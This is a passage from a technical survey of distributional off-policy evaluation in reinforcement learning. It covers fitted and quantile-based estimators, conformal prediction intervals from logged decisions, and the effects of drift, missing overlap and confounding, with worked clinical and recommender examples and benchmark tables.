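where N is the number of logged transitions and p_min is the share of them that come from the rarest combination of state and action. If that share is 0.1%, the bound is a thousand times larger than 1/√N. With continuous states, the log has to cover the states and actions that π reaches. This is a milder condition than having complete episodes that resemble those of π.

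A more flexible model also needs more data. Hong and colleagues measure flexibility by a number between 0 and 2. When that number is 0.5, halving the error bound takes about 6 times as many transitions with the Cramér loss and 16 times as many with FLE. When it is 1 or higher, the bound for FLE doesn't shrink no matter how many transitions are added.

The strongest assumption is completeness, which requires that for every distribution the model can represent, it can also represent the result of the next round. A model that allows only normal distributions violates this assumption in the dosing example, because the correct distribution has two peaks. Maximum likelihood would fit a normal distribution with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 6. The mean is correct, but the estimated probability of a return of −10 or less is 0.13% instead of 10%, and the 10% CVaR is −2.5 instead of −10,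 errors that more data would not correct. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that completeness may be too restrictive in practice.

### Fitted evaluation in a linear system and seven Atari games

The first test was a linear quadratic regulator, a standard control problem in which the state changes linearly and the reward is a quadratic function of the state and action, plus normal noise. Over 50 simulations with 300 transitions each, the average Wasserstein-1 error of the FDE methods ranged from 0.26 to 0.63. With 1,000 transitions, it was about 0.1 for all of them. FLE's error fell only from 1.57 to 1.48, which Hong and colleagues attribute to noise from the random returns it draws to approximate each target.

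An error of 0.1 is small compared with the returns' standard deviation of about 7. But the researchers had built the correct shape and variance into the model, so it only had to learn the mean. The test shows that the iteration converges, but not that it can estimate an unknown tail.

In the harder Atari test, the target policy was a trained game-playing policy that took a random action 30% of the time, and the behaviour policy was the same policy with 40% random actions. Hong and colleagues represented each return distribution as a mixture of up to 200 normal distributions and averaged the results over five runs. The baselines included FLE and QR-DQN, which learns a fixed set of quantiles. The table gives the Wasserstein-1 errors with 10,000 logged transitions and 200 components or quantiles. For the last column, the behaviour policy took random actions 80% of the time, or 50% in Enduro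 and Pong.

| Game | KL | Energy distance | FLE | QR-DQN | Total variation | KL, more random log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 1.68 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.83 | 9.86 | 2.12 |
| Breakout | 2.90 | 3.23 | 4.06 | 3.19 | 10.90 | 6.17 |
| Enduro | 11.65 | 11.71 | 12.11 | 12.55 | 19.24 | 15.81 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 1.97 | 3.17 | 3.01 | 3.79 | 9.24 | 7.52 |
| Pong | 2.04 | 2.04 | over 100 | 2.67 | 4.98 | 2.19 |
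| Qbert | 9.98 | 10.59 | over 100 | 10.90 | 21.80 | 13.90 |
| Space Invaders | 2.07 | 2.67 | 2.43 | 3.14 | 15.37 | 6.18 |

KL did better than FLE and QR-DQN in every game, and total variation failed, as the theory predicts. But KL was sometimes unstable. In one Pong setting with 5,000 transitions and ten components, its average error was 92.

Coverage mattered more than the choice among the sound losses. In Kung-Fu Master, KL's error nearly quadrupled with the more random log and ended up not far below total variation's. Collecting more of the same kind of data, 10,000 transitions instead of 2,000, reduced the error only from 8.05 to 7.52.

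These errors are also for return distributions pooled over all the situations the target policy visits. An overestimate in one situation can cancel an underestimate in another, so the error for an individual starting state may be larger.

### Quantile regression, with the level as an input

*Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* approaches the same equation differently. Its method, DQPOPE, learns the quantile function, from which an operator can get every quantile and compute the CVaR.

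Quantile regression relies on an asymmetric loss. For a level τ and a guess q, the loss for an outcome y is

- τ · (y − q) if the outcome is above the guess;
- (1 − τ) · (q − y) if it is below.

At the 5% level, a guess that is too high by some amount costs 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so the best guess has only about 5% of outcomes below it. Take ten patients from the dosing example, nine with a return of 10 and one with −10:

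| Guess | Total loss, 5% level | Total loss, 15% level |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 9 | 27 |
| 0 | 14 | 22 |
| 10 | 19 | 17 |

The best guess is −10 for the 5% quantile and 10 for the 15% quantile, and both are correct. Quantile regression is robust to extreme values because a quantile doesn't depend on how extreme the outcomes beyond it are.

Earlier quantile methods such as QR-DQN learn quantiles at fixed levels. With four quantiles, the levels are 12.5%, 37.5%, 62.5% and 87.5%. In the example, all four quantiles equal 10, so the estimated distribution omits the bad outcome, and every later round builds on that estimate. DQPOPE uses a neural network that takes the level as an input, along with the state and action. For each transition, it draws a random level, looks up that quantile of the next state's return, multiplies it by γ and adds the reward. The result is a random draw from the currently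 estimated distribution. DQPOPE then trains the network on this value, using the quantile loss at a second random level.

### Does the whole distribution cost no more than the mean?

The main theorem about DQPOPE states that its Wasserstein-1 error shrinks at the rate

N^(−β/(2β + d)),

where d is the number of input dimensions and β here measures the smoothness of the quantile function that the network has to learn. This equals the best rate for methods that estimate only the mean. If β is 2 and d is 4, for example, the error shrinks as N^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as many transitions for either purpose.

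The result is plausible because each observed return carries information about every threshold. But it compares only how fast the errors shrink, ignoring constants and powers of log N, and it applies to an error averaged over all quantile levels, so the error in the tail can be much larger. If the Wasserstein-1 error is e, the CVaR error can be as large as e/α, or 20e for the 5% CVaR, because the whole discrepancy may lie in the worst fraction α. At a rate of N^(−1/4), guaranteeing the same accuracy for the 5% CVaR as for the mean would take 20⁴, or 160,000, times as much data. At a rate of 1/√N, it would take 400 times as much, the same factor as in the one-step guarantees.

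The proof also requires the quantile loss to behave like a squared error near the true quantile function. The paper's supplement shows that this holds if, within some fixed distance of any quantile, the change in the CDF is bounded below and above by positive constants times the distance moved. The dosing example violates this sufficient condition because its CDF is flat between −10 and 10.

No distribution can satisfy the condition as stated, because it covers every level between 0 and 1. Below the 0.1% quantile, the CDF can fall by at most 0.001, however far one moves. The quantile loss also changes little there. A guess 100 below the 0.1% quantile increases the expected loss by at most 0.1, so training hardly corrects it. The theorem's assumptions are therefore reasonable for the middle of a smooth distribution but doubtful in the extreme tail.

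### Quantile regression in CartPole, a toy problem and intensive care

In CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, the researchers compared DQPOPE's estimate with 1,000 returns simulated under the target policy. The error fell steadily as the log grew. The estimated quantiles closely matched the true ones when the data came from the target policy. Estimates became less accurate as the share of random actions in the log rose from 0% to 60%.

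The toy problem had two states and one random reward. DQPOPE and a conventional network trained with squared error each used 3,200 samples to estimate the mean reward. DQPOPE computes the mean by averaging its estimates at several random quantile levels. The table gives their mean squared errors over 100 repetitions, in thousandths.

| Reward distribution | Conventional network | DQPOPE, 4 levels | DQPOPE, 32 levels |
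|---|---|---|---|
| Very heavy tails (Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom) | 11.3 | 7.21 | 0.93 |
| Moderately heavy tails (10 degrees of freedom) | 8.05 | 4.50 | 0.61 |
| Normal | 3.75 | 4.73 | 0.62 |

DQPOPE with 32 levels was clearly better than the conventional network, but the network was a weak baseline. For normally distributed rewards with a variance of 1, averaging 3,200 of them gives a mean squared error of 0.31 in these units, half that of DQPOPE and a twelfth of the network's.

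The third test used MIMIC-III, a database with records of more than 40,000 critical care patients at a Boston hospital. The researchers selected patients with sepsis and compared four policies for giving intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). One policy was learned, one chose doses at random, one always chose high doses, and one always chose low doses. DQPOPE separated the learned policy from the others more clearly than the conventional network did.

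The true values of these policies are unknown, though, so a clearer separation is not necessarily more accurate. The scores also came from weighted importance sampling on held-out patients, so the evaluation still relied on the reweighting that the method avoids.

The Atari study by Hong and colleagues gives some reason for caution. It did not test DQPOPE, but it included implicit quantile networks, an earlier method that also takes the quantile level as an input. In six of the seven games, the networks' error was about the same as that of total variation, possibly because of how the researchers trained them.

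### Why the tail is the most fragile part

Iwaki and Osogami (2026), in *Distorted Distributional Policy Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how the error of one round of evaluation varies along the distribution. With n records of a state and action, the standard error of the estimated quantile at level τ is, for large n, at most

√(τ(1 − τ) / n) / f,

where f is the probability density at the true quantile. The numerator gets smaller towards the tails, but in most distributions the density falls faster. For a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and 10,000 records, the formula gives:

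| Quantile | Density there | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.399 | 0.013 |
| 5% | 0.103 | 0.021 |
| 1% | 0.027 | 0.037 |
| 0.1% | 0.0034 | 0.094 |

Estimating the 0.1% quantile as accurately as the median would require about 56 times as many records. This comparison covers the error from a single round, and later rounds build on that error.

Offline learning algorithms often guard against such errors by deliberately underestimating returns. An earlier method, CODAC, subtracts the same amount from every quantile of a given state and action. These reductions accumulate, so with γ = 0.99, subtracting 0.1 in each round lowers the final estimate by 10. A reduction large enough to guard against errors at the 0.1% quantile is about seven times larger than necessary at the median.

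Distorted distributional evaluation lowers its return estimates more where they are less certain. Iwaki and Osogami train ten networks and, at each quantile level, subtract half the standard deviation of the networks' predictions. They tested the method in a simulated inventory problem, using a log that mixed an expert's decisions with random ones. Over ten runs, the method learned more stably than CODAC and ended with a better policy by both mean return and 10% CVaR.

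This is evidence that uneven pessimism helps choose a policy, in one environment and with the best settings found for each method. The experiment did not check whether the estimated quantiles were correct. A guaranteed lower bound would require the true density, which nobody knows, and disagreement among the networks is only a substitute for it. If no logged patient had a bad reaction to a dose, all ten networks may predict that the dose is safe.

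Mohammadi and colleagues encounter the same difficulty with a different representation. They estimate a kernel embedding, a summary of the distribution from which averages of sufficiently smooth functions can be computed directly. This works for several outcomes at once, such as a treatment's benefits, side effects and cost. But recovering a tail probability takes a separate step, which they describe as generally ill-posed, meaning that small errors in the summary can become large errors in the probability.

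### Reweighting or a learned model

Reweighting is attractive because it requires few assumptions. With recorded propensities and overlap, it is unbiased even if the state is not Markov, and it doesn't require choosing a class of distributions. It also comes with bounds, such as UnO's, that an operator can compute from the log without knowing how smooth the true quantile function is. When there is too little data, these bounds are wide, so the operator can see that the log is insufficient to evaluate the policy.

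In long episodes, however, reweighting may leave almost no usable data. Hong and colleagues ran no reweighting baseline in the Atari games, but their settings allow a rough calculation. With γ = 0.95, rewards more than 60 steps ahead count for less than 5% of their value. In a game with six actions, the 10,000 transitions form about 167 stretches of 60 steps. When the behaviour policy takes 40% random actions, those stretches carry about as much information as 26 from the target policy. With 80% random actions, the average squared weight over 60 steps is around 10¹⁵, which makes reweighting useless. The learned evaluator lost accuracy too, but in Space Invaders its error of 6.18 was well below the 15.37 of the failed total variation method.

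The drawback of learned evaluators is that their errors are hard to detect. The normal distribution in the dosing example had the right mean, and its curve would look reasonable on a plot. Its estimates would also hardly change from one large log to another, so a bootstrap interval would be narrow but centered on the wrong value.

An operator can catch some of these errors by using the same evaluator to estimate the return distribution of the behaviour policy, whose returns are in the log. If the estimated lower tail doesn't match the logged one, there is a problem with the state description, the model class or the training, and the estimate for the target policy is unreliable too. A match is weaker evidence that the target policy's estimate is right, because that policy may visit states that the behaviour policy rarely reached. If the log also contains propensities, the doubly robust recursion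 can correct the learned model with weighted data, but this brings back some of the variance.

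## Predicting the outcome for one individual: conformal intervals from logged decisions

A patient about to start on a new dosing policy may want to know what range of outcomes to expect. Even a perfect estimate of the population CDF gives every patient the same range. If 90% of all returns lie between −20 and 10, that range is too wide for someone whose glucose is always steady and perhaps too narrow for someone whose glucose swings. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (Taufiq, Ton and colleagues, 2022) uses the log to give each individual a prediction interval, a range that contains that person's outcome with a stated probability. Its method, COPP, is for one-step decisions.

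### A margin from past errors

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to set a margin for its next prediction. Suppose first that the policy stays the same. The operator fits a model to one part of the log and sets aside another part as calibration records. Each calibration record gets a score, such as the absolute error of the model's prediction. With 19 calibration patients and a target of 90% coverage, the margin is the 18th smallest error. If that error is 30 mg/dL and the model predicts an average glucose of 150 mg/dL for the next patient, the interval runs from 120 to 180 mg/dL.

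If all 20 patients come from the same population, the new patient's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20, so the chance that it is one of the 18 smallest is 18/20, or 90%. This holds for any model and any distribution of outcomes. A poor model makes larger errors and so has wider intervals, but its coverage, the share of outcomes inside the intervals, is still at least 90%. With fewer than nine calibration patients, no finite margin is large enough to guarantee 90%.

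Scoring by absolute error gives everyone an interval of the same width. Taufiq and colleagues instead predict a low and a high quantile for each person. Their score is how far the outcome falls outside this range, and it is negative if the outcome falls inside. The method then moves both ends outward or inward by the same amount, so patients whose outcomes vary more still get wider intervals.

### Weighting outcomes instead of actions

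Under a new policy, some outcomes become more common, so their calibration records should count more. COPP gives each record the weight

w(x, y) = P(y | x, π) / P(y | x, β),

which is the probability of outcome y in situation x under the target policy, divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. It equals the average of the ordinary importance weights over the actions that could have led to that outcome.

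These weights can be much closer to 1 than the ordinary ones. In the clinic from the first section, the ordinary weights are 0.5 and 3. If the old treatment works for 80% of patients and the new one for 90%, raising the new treatment's share from 20% to 60% lifts the overall success rate only from 82% to 86%. A success therefore gets a weight of 0.86/0.82 ≈ 1.05 and a failure 0.14/0.18 ≈ 0.78.

The margin is now a weighted quantile of the scores. The new patient's weight is assigned to an infinitely large score because the real score is still unknown. Since this weight depends on the patient's outcome, COPP tries many candidate outcomes and keeps those whose scores are no larger than the quantile.

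Suppose 15 calibration records have a weight of 0.5 each and four have a weight of 3 each, for a total of 19.5. A candidate outcome with a weight of 3 then makes up 3/22.5, or 13%, of the new total. This is more than 10%, so the 90% quantile is infinite and COPP has to keep the candidate, however implausible it is. With ten times as many records, the candidate's share is only 1.5% and COPP can rule it out.

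### What errors in the weights cost

To estimate the weights, Taufiq and colleagues fit one model of the behaviour policy and another of the outcomes of each action. They draw actions from the target policy and the fitted behaviour policy, average the predicted probability of y over each set of actions, and divide the target policy's average by the behaviour policy's. The log doesn't need to contain propensities, but it must record everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome, as it must for the learned evaluators in the previous section.

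With exact weights, coverage is at least 90% for a log of any size. With estimated weights, it is at least 90% − Δ, where Δ is half the average absolute error of the weights. If that average error is 0.1, coverage is at least 85%. The operator can't calculate Δ without knowing the true weights.

Taufiq and colleagues also bound Δ by the error of the outcome model, assuming known propensities. If every predicted probability is within a factor of Γ of the true one, their proof gives Δ ≤ (Γ² − 1)/2, although they state a bound twice as large. The loss is at most about 5 percentage points for Γ = 1.05, but could be as much as 62 for Γ = 1.5, which would leave little of the guarantee.

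An operator could also take the interval directly from the outcome model, but some of the model's errors cancel only when it is used to compute the weights. If the model overstates the probability of an outcome by the same factor for every action, the ratio that defines the weight is still correct.

### Coverage and width in the tests

In the synthetic test, the outcome was x times the action's number (1 to 4), plus noise. The behaviour policy took one particular action, chosen according to x, 10% of the time. The target policy that differed most from it took that action 70% of the time, which gives an ordinary weight of 7. The table shows averages over ten runs with 5,000 calibration records.

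| Method | Coverage, same policy | Width | Coverage, most different policy | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPP | 90% | 9.1 | 91% | 10.0 |
| COPP with true weights | 90% | 8.9 | 90% | 9.6 |
| Conformal prediction without weights | 90% | 9.0 | 85% | 9.0 |
| Outcome model alone | 90% | 8.8 | 87% | 8.3 |
| Quantiles of the reweighted population CDF | 89% | 24.1 | 94% | 43.1 |

The population intervals had high coverage but were too wide to be of much use to an individual. For a person with x = 0, the outcome is pure noise, and an interval about 3.3 wide contains it 90% of the time. The population interval for the same person was 43 wide.

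In another test, the action was a continuous dose. COPP's coverage fell below 90% once the target policy's average dose was about two standard deviations from the behaviour policy's. With the true weights, coverage stayed above 90%, so the failure came from estimating the weights where overlap was poor.

The real data came from Microsoft and contained 30,000 pairs of users and websites, each with a relevance score from 0 to 4. A policy recommended one of five websites, and COPP predicted a set of possible scores. Its coverage was 89% to 91% for all five target policies, while the outcome model alone covered 96% to 99%. But Taufiq and colleagues don't report the size of the sets, and a set with all five scores would always contain the true one. The policies were fairly similar, with no ordinary weight above 1.8.

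### Average coverage can hide a badly served group

The 90% guarantee is for marginal coverage, which is an average over people. For example, if the intervals contain the outcomes of 190 of 200 patients with steady glucose and 80 of 100 with erratic glucose, overall coverage is 270/300, or 90%. But coverage in the erratic group is only 80%, and that group accounts for 20 of the 30 misses.

Conditional coverage means that the interval contains the outcome 90% of the time for every value of x. No method can guarantee this without further assumptions. Taufiq and colleagues prove that COPP approaches it as the log grows, provided that the estimates of the weights and the target policy's quantiles become ever more accurate. In their experiments, they use the behaviour policy's quantiles instead. Wan, Li and Wu (2025) point out in *PAC Off-Policy Prediction of Contextual Bandits* that intervals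 built this way need not converge to the ideal ones, even with perfect quantile estimates.

An operator who knows the relevant groups in advance can calibrate each one separately, if each has enough records. Taufiq and colleagues tried this on the Microsoft data, using relevance scores as the groups. Ordinary COPP covered 89.6% of all cases and 95% of those with the top score, which made up 78% of test cases. Coverage was only 53% for cases with a true score of 1, so the sets often left out the true score when the recommendation was poor. Separate calibration raised coverage for these cases to 100% and overall coverage to 94%.

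### Selecting records to avoid an outcome model

*Conformal Off-Policy Prediction* (Zhang, Shi and Luo, 2022) selects logged records whose outcomes are distributed as they would be under the target policy. For each record, it draws a second action with probabilities proportional to π/β and keeps the record if the second action matches the logged one.

In the clinic, these ratios are 0.5 for the old treatment and 3 for the new one, so the second action is the old treatment with probability 1/7 and the new one with probability 6/7. About 11 of the 80 patients on the old treatment remain, and about 17 of the 20 on the new one, which matches the target policy's split of 40% to 60%. Drawing the second action from the target policy itself would instead keep 32 and 12, a split of about 73% to 27%.

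The selection may keep more records in some situations than in others, and a weight that depends only on x corrects for this. With recorded propensities, coverage is at least 90% for any log size, even if the outcome model is wrong. When Zhang and colleagues gave both methods a wrong outcome model in a simulation, COPP's coverage got worse and theirs didn't. They also tested four versions of their method on data from an experiment on a short-video platform, where pop-ups encouraged people to use the search function, and coverage was between 89.6% and 91.0%.

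The method works only with a discrete set of actions, and it would require the clinic to discard 71 of its 100 records. Zhang and colleagues reduce this waste by repeating the selection many times and combining the intervals, or by weighting all the records instead.

### A guarantee for the log in hand

Marginal coverage is also an average over the logs an operator might have collected. Suppose the calibration set has 100 records from the target policy. Ordinary conformal prediction uses the 91st smallest error as the margin, and 45% of such calibration sets produce intervals with true coverage below 90%.

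Wan and colleagues limit the probability that a calibration set gives coverage below 90% to a chosen δ, and call the resulting intervals "probably approximately correct" (PAC). Their margin allows at most k misses among the calibration records. They choose the largest k for which intervals with a true coverage of exactly 90% would have k or fewer misses with a probability of at most δ. With 100 records and δ = 10%, k is 5, so the margin is the 95th smallest error, and only about 6% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. At this δ, a finite interval requires at least 22 records, compared with nine without the limit.

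To obtain these records from another policy's log, Wan and colleagues keep each one with a probability equal to its ordinary importance weight divided by the largest possible weight. The clinic would keep the records of all patients on the new treatment and a sixth of those on the old one. If the largest weight were 1,000, only one record in a thousand would remain on average. In the continuous-dose test above, the weights have no upper limit, so this method doesn't apply. If the propensities are estimated, coverage can fall short of the target by the average error of the weights.

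In a simulation with 2,000 records and a target of 80%, COPP's coverage was generally below the target because its outcome model was wrong. The PAC intervals reached the target in most runs and were only moderately wider, even with δ = 1%. The largest weight was 2, so about half of the records remained. The guarantee is for average coverage over people, so coverage in the erratic group could be too low even when the guarantee holds.

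### Individual predictions over many steps

The multi-step version of the method by Zhang and colleagues keeps an episode only if the second action matches the logged one at every step. With two actions and identical policies, they match half the time at each step, so only one in 32 five-step episodes remains. Coverage was still generally close to 90% in simulations with three to five steps, but Zhang and colleagues expect the method to be inefficient for long episodes.

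In *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2023) extend COPP to episodes and test it on stock ordering over 20 and 40 steps. The weight becomes the product of action ratios, averaged over episodes with the same starting state and return. In long episodes, most of these products are close to zero, so a neural network trained to predict them may learn to output zero. Foffano and colleagues use averages from the log instead.

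Foffano and colleagues also improved the margin by calibrating each end of the interval separately. Suppose the predicted range for the behaviour policy is 0 to 10, but outcomes under the target policy lie between 10 and 20. Moving both ends outward by the same amount gives an interval of roughly −10 to 20, while calibrating them separately gives roughly 10 to 20. In their tests, separate calibration produced shorter intervals when the policies differed.

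*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (Gan, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines reweighting with a learned return distribution to handle episodes without a fixed end. The method adds up the logged rewards for k steps, then draws the rest of the return from the learned distribution. The weights therefore contain only k action ratios and a correction for differences in the starting state. In simulations with γ = 0.8, coverage was close to 90% for every k from 1 to 5, while intervals taken directly from the learned distribution covered too few outcomes.

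With a larger k, the method depends less on the learned distribution, but the weights are harder to estimate. The guarantee accounts for errors in both, though it holds only in the limit of many calibration records. The error term for the learned distribution is proportional to √(γᵏ), so raising k from 1 to 5 reduces it by 36% if γ = 0.8, but only by 2% if γ = 0.99. Gan and colleagues leave open how to choose k.

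### Outcomes outside the interval

Like a quantile, a prediction interval doesn't show how bad the outcomes beyond it are. Under the clinic's target policy, 97% of patients have a return of 10 or 12 and 3% have −28, so a valid 90% interval can run from 10 to 12 and leave out the −28.

A 99% interval would have to include the bad outcome and run from −28 to 12. But the interval would be the same if 30% of patients had that outcome instead of 3%, so the operator would still need to estimate the CDF to calculate CVaR.

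## When the log does not fit the assumptions: a recommender whose users change

Chandak and colleagues also tested UnO on a recommender with five items, whose appeal to users changed over 1,000 logged episodes. The behaviour policy picked items uniformly at random. The target policy was close to optimal for episode 1,001, and the task was to predict its return distribution in that episode. They repeated the test with appeal changing at several speeds, and once with no change.

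UnO's ordinary band approximately contained the true future CDF when users' interests were fixed (speed zero), but not when they drifted, and at high speeds it was far from the true CDF. The band describes an average over the whole log, but the target policy favours items that will be popular just after the log ends, some of which may have been unpopular for most of the log.

More data from the same period wouldn't help. Suppose the target policy always shows one item, and the probability that a user dislikes it rises steadily from 0 to 20% over the log. The logging policy showed that item with probability 0.2, so each record of it has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. With 1,000 episodes, the weighted estimate is about 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 14%. With 100,000 episodes over the same period, the interval narrows to between 9.6% and 10.4%, but the true probability at release is still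 20%.

### Forecasting each point of the CDF

UnO can forecast the curve instead of averaging it. At a key point κ, episode i contributes the value ρᵢ · 1{Gᵢ ≤ κ}, which on average equals Fᵢ(κ), the target policy's CDF in that episode. A single value is very noisy. In the example it is always 0 or 5. But a regression on the episode number can find the trend in these values, provided that

Fᵢ(κ) = c₁φ₁(i) + c₂φ₂(i) + … + c_dφ_d(i)

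for every past episode and for the future one. The functions φ are chosen in advance and could be a constant and a few sine and cosine waves. Least squares estimates the coefficients c, and setting i = 1,001 gives the forecast.

The intervals come from the wild bootstrap, which takes each episode's deviation from the fitted trend, multiplies it by a random number that averages zero, adds it back to the trend and fits the trend again. Repeating this many times shows how much the forecast varies. Unlike the ordinary bootstrap, this method keeps every episode in its place in time, and it allows some episodes to be noisier than others. The intervals' coverage is approximate, with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of episodes.

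In the recommender test, the forecast band was more accurate than the ordinary one whenever interests drifted, and it widened as the fluctuations grew. Without drift, the ordinary band was tighter. In the example above, fitting a straight line gives a forecast of about 20%, with a 95% interval from roughly 9% to 31%, which is 2.4 times as wide as the interval around the wrong value. Even if nothing has changed, fitting a line instead of a constant doubles the standard error at the end of the log, so reaching the same accuracy takes four times as many episodes.

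Chandak and colleagues suggest using flexible functions and checking them with goodness-of-fit tests. These tests can reject a trend that doesn't fit the past data, but they can't show that a trend that does fit will continue.

### An abrupt shift of known size

A clinic may want to use a treatment policy in a population that differs from the one in its log, in which case there is no trend to extrapolate. If the clinic assumes that the target policy's CDFs in the two populations differ by at most ε at any point, UnO lowers the lower edge of its band by ε and raises the upper edge by ε, keeping both between 0 and 1. The widened band has the same coverage guarantee as the original.

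This costs little for the mean but a lot for the tail. Suppose ε = 0.02, returns lie between 0 and 100, and the log is so large that the old CDF is known exactly. The mean can fall by at most 2. But the band now has to allow for an extra 2% of patients with a return of 0, and they could make up 40% of the worst 5%. If the worst 5% of patients all had a return of 50 before, the 5% CVaR could fall to

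(0.02 × 0 + 0.03 × 50) / 0.05 = 30.

The 1% CVaR could fall to 0. To guarantee that at most 5% of the new patients fall below some limit, the operator would have to show that at most 3% of the old patients did.

The log doesn't determine ε. An operator could measure how much the old policy's return distribution differed between past years or between clinics, but this would only suggest a plausible value. The next population could differ more, and the target policy's return distribution might change more in response than the old policy's would.

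### Situations where the log is silent

Suppose a clinic has never given a new treatment to pregnant patients, who account for 3% of its records, and the target policy would give it to everyone. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, with higher values better. The ordinary weighted CDF ends at about 0.97 instead of 1 because it leaves out pregnant patients' outcomes under the treatment, and this makes the policy look safer.

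*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, whose method requires recorded propensities, fills this gap by assuming the worst case. Where the behaviour policy never takes the target policy's action, the method sets the CDF to 1 at every threshold, as if the patient were certain to have the worst possible outcome. If the worst-off of the other patients score 0.5, the estimated 5% CVaR is (0.03 × 0 + 0.02 × 0.5) / 0.05 = 0.2. Setting the CDF to 0 instead would assume the best possible outcome and give a CVaR of 0.5.

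With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the estimated CDF is at most

(σ + 1) · √(8 · ln(8/δ) / n) + r,

where σ is again the root mean square of 1/β for the target policy's actions, with records without overlap counted as zero, and r is the share of such records. If the clinic gave the new treatment to half of its other patients, σ is 1.97. At 95% confidence, the first term is 0.06 with 100,000 records and 0.006 with 10 million. The second is 0.03 in both cases.

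An operator who only wants to rule out bad outcomes doesn't need to add r. The fill-in already assigns these patients the worst outcome, so it can't make the CDF too low. Subtracting r again, as the method does when it compares policies, penalizes missing overlap twice.

The doubly robust version relies on a model's predictions for the patients without overlap. Its extra error is the model's average error for them, which could be much less than 3%. But the log has no outcomes to check those predictions against.

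The method's main purpose is to choose a policy. It computes a lower bound on each candidate's risk measure and picks the policy with the highest bound. The chosen policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the best policy's margin of error, however poorly the log covers the others. An earlier method for the mean rejects every policy that lacks full overlap. The paper attributes the improvement to estimating the whole distribution, although an operator who knows the lowest possible return could fill in the mean in the same way.

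The paper also concludes that optimizing a general risk measure takes no more data than optimizing the mean, but this is true only of the rate at which the shortfall shrinks as the log grows. The bound still grows with the measure's Lipschitz constant, so the 5% CVaR can take 400 times as many records as the mean. The paper's proof that no method can beat this rate is also less convincing for CVaR than for the mean. It assumes that two different outcome distributions always differ in risk, but two policies that differ only outside the worst 5% of outcomes have the same 5% CVaR.

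### Propensities that nobody recorded

Doctors don't record the probability with which they chose a treatment. The operator can estimate it from the log, by counting or with a classifier that predicts the action from the situation, and use the estimate in the denominator of the weight.

Using estimated propensities can even make the estimate less variable. In the clinic from the first section, the behaviour policy gives the new treatment 20% of the time and the target policy 60%. Suppose 25 of 100 logged patients got it. With the true propensities, the weights add up to 25 × 3 + 75 × 0.5 = 112.5. With the estimated propensities of 25% and 75%, the weights are 2.4 and 0.533 and add up to 100, which corrects for the log having five more treated patients than expected. Chandak and colleagues argue that existing results on estimated propensities carry over to the CDF at a single threshold, because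 it is a mean. *Off-Policy Risk Assessment in Contextual Bandits* leaves open whether the reduction in variance also extends to risk measures.

The operator loses UnO's guaranteed band, but can still use the estimate and approximate bootstrap intervals. As the log grows, the estimate converges to the truth if the log contains everything that influenced the doctors' choices and the propensity model can represent how they chose. The doubly robust estimator needs only one of its two models to be right, but both are fit to the same records, so both can be wrong if doctors reacted to something missing from the log.

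### Causes missing from the log

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded factor that influences both the action and the outcome. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (Jeunen and London, 2023) gives a two-item example in which a hidden confounder reverses the ranking of two policies. One item appeals to everyone equally, and 70% of users accept it. The other is a niche item that its fans always accept and other users never accept.

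Suppose 40 of 100 users are fans. The old recommender had data identifying them and showed each user the better item 90% of the time. The log doesn't record who is a fan.

| | Shown the niche item | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| 40 fans | 36 | 36 |
| 60 other users | 6 | 0 |

In the log, 36 of the 42 users who saw the niche item (86%) accepted it. An operator who estimates its propensity as 42% gives each of these records a weight of 1/0.42 and concludes that showing everyone the niche item would work better than showing everyone the general one. The estimated probability of a rejection under the niche policy is 14%, but the true probability is 60%. A larger log has the same bias, and Jeunen and London found that the wrong policy still won with two million simulated records. With these numbers, the estimates rank the two policies correctly only if the old recommender made the wrong choice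 more than 22% of the time.

Recorded propensities solve the problem even if the log doesn't show which users are fans. Each of the 36 fans' records has a propensity of 0.9 and a weight of 1.11, while each of the other six has a propensity of 0.1 and a weight of 10. The estimated probability of a rejection is 6 × 10 / 100 = 60%, which is correct. Chandak and colleagues give the example of automated loan approval, where an old system may have used race or gender and a new one may not. UnO can evaluate the new system without these attributes, as long as the log includes the probability of each decision the old system made.

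#### How much confounding would change the conclusion?

Without recorded propensities, the operator can calculate how wrong the estimate could be for a given amount of confounding. Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, do this for the whole distribution of losses in one-step decisions. They assume that the true odds of each action differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor Γ. Γ = 1 means that the estimated propensities are exactly right. If b is the estimated propensity, the true weight lies between

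π · [1 + (1/b − 1)/Γ] and π · [1 + Γ · (1/b − 1)].

To find the worst case, the method gives the highest possible weights to losses above a threshold and the lowest possible weights to the rest. It also allows for the next person's unknown weight, but the figures below leave out this allowance. The figures use the clinic's typical log of 100 patients, one of whom had the bad outcome, a return of −28.

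| Γ | Weight, new treatment | Weight, old treatment | Bad outcome, highest frequency | 5% CVaR, lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.0% | −12.8 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 to 4.2 | 0.47 to 0.55 | 5.0% | −28 |
| 2 | 1.8 to 5.4 | 0.45 to 0.6 | 7.1% | −28 |
| 3 | 1.4 to 7.8 | 0.43 to 0.7 | 11.3% | −28 |

Γ = 1.5 is a modest amount of confounding. If a patient's estimated chance of getting the new treatment is 20%, the true chance is between 14% and 27%. This much confounding is already enough for the bad outcome to fill the entire worst 5%.

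Ek and colleagues' method gives a limit that the next person's loss will stay below with at least a chosen probability. The guarantee holds for a log of any size if Γ is large enough, and it also covers errors from a badly chosen propensity model. The log can't show how large Γ should be, so they recommend recalculating the limit with larger and larger values until it is no longer informative.

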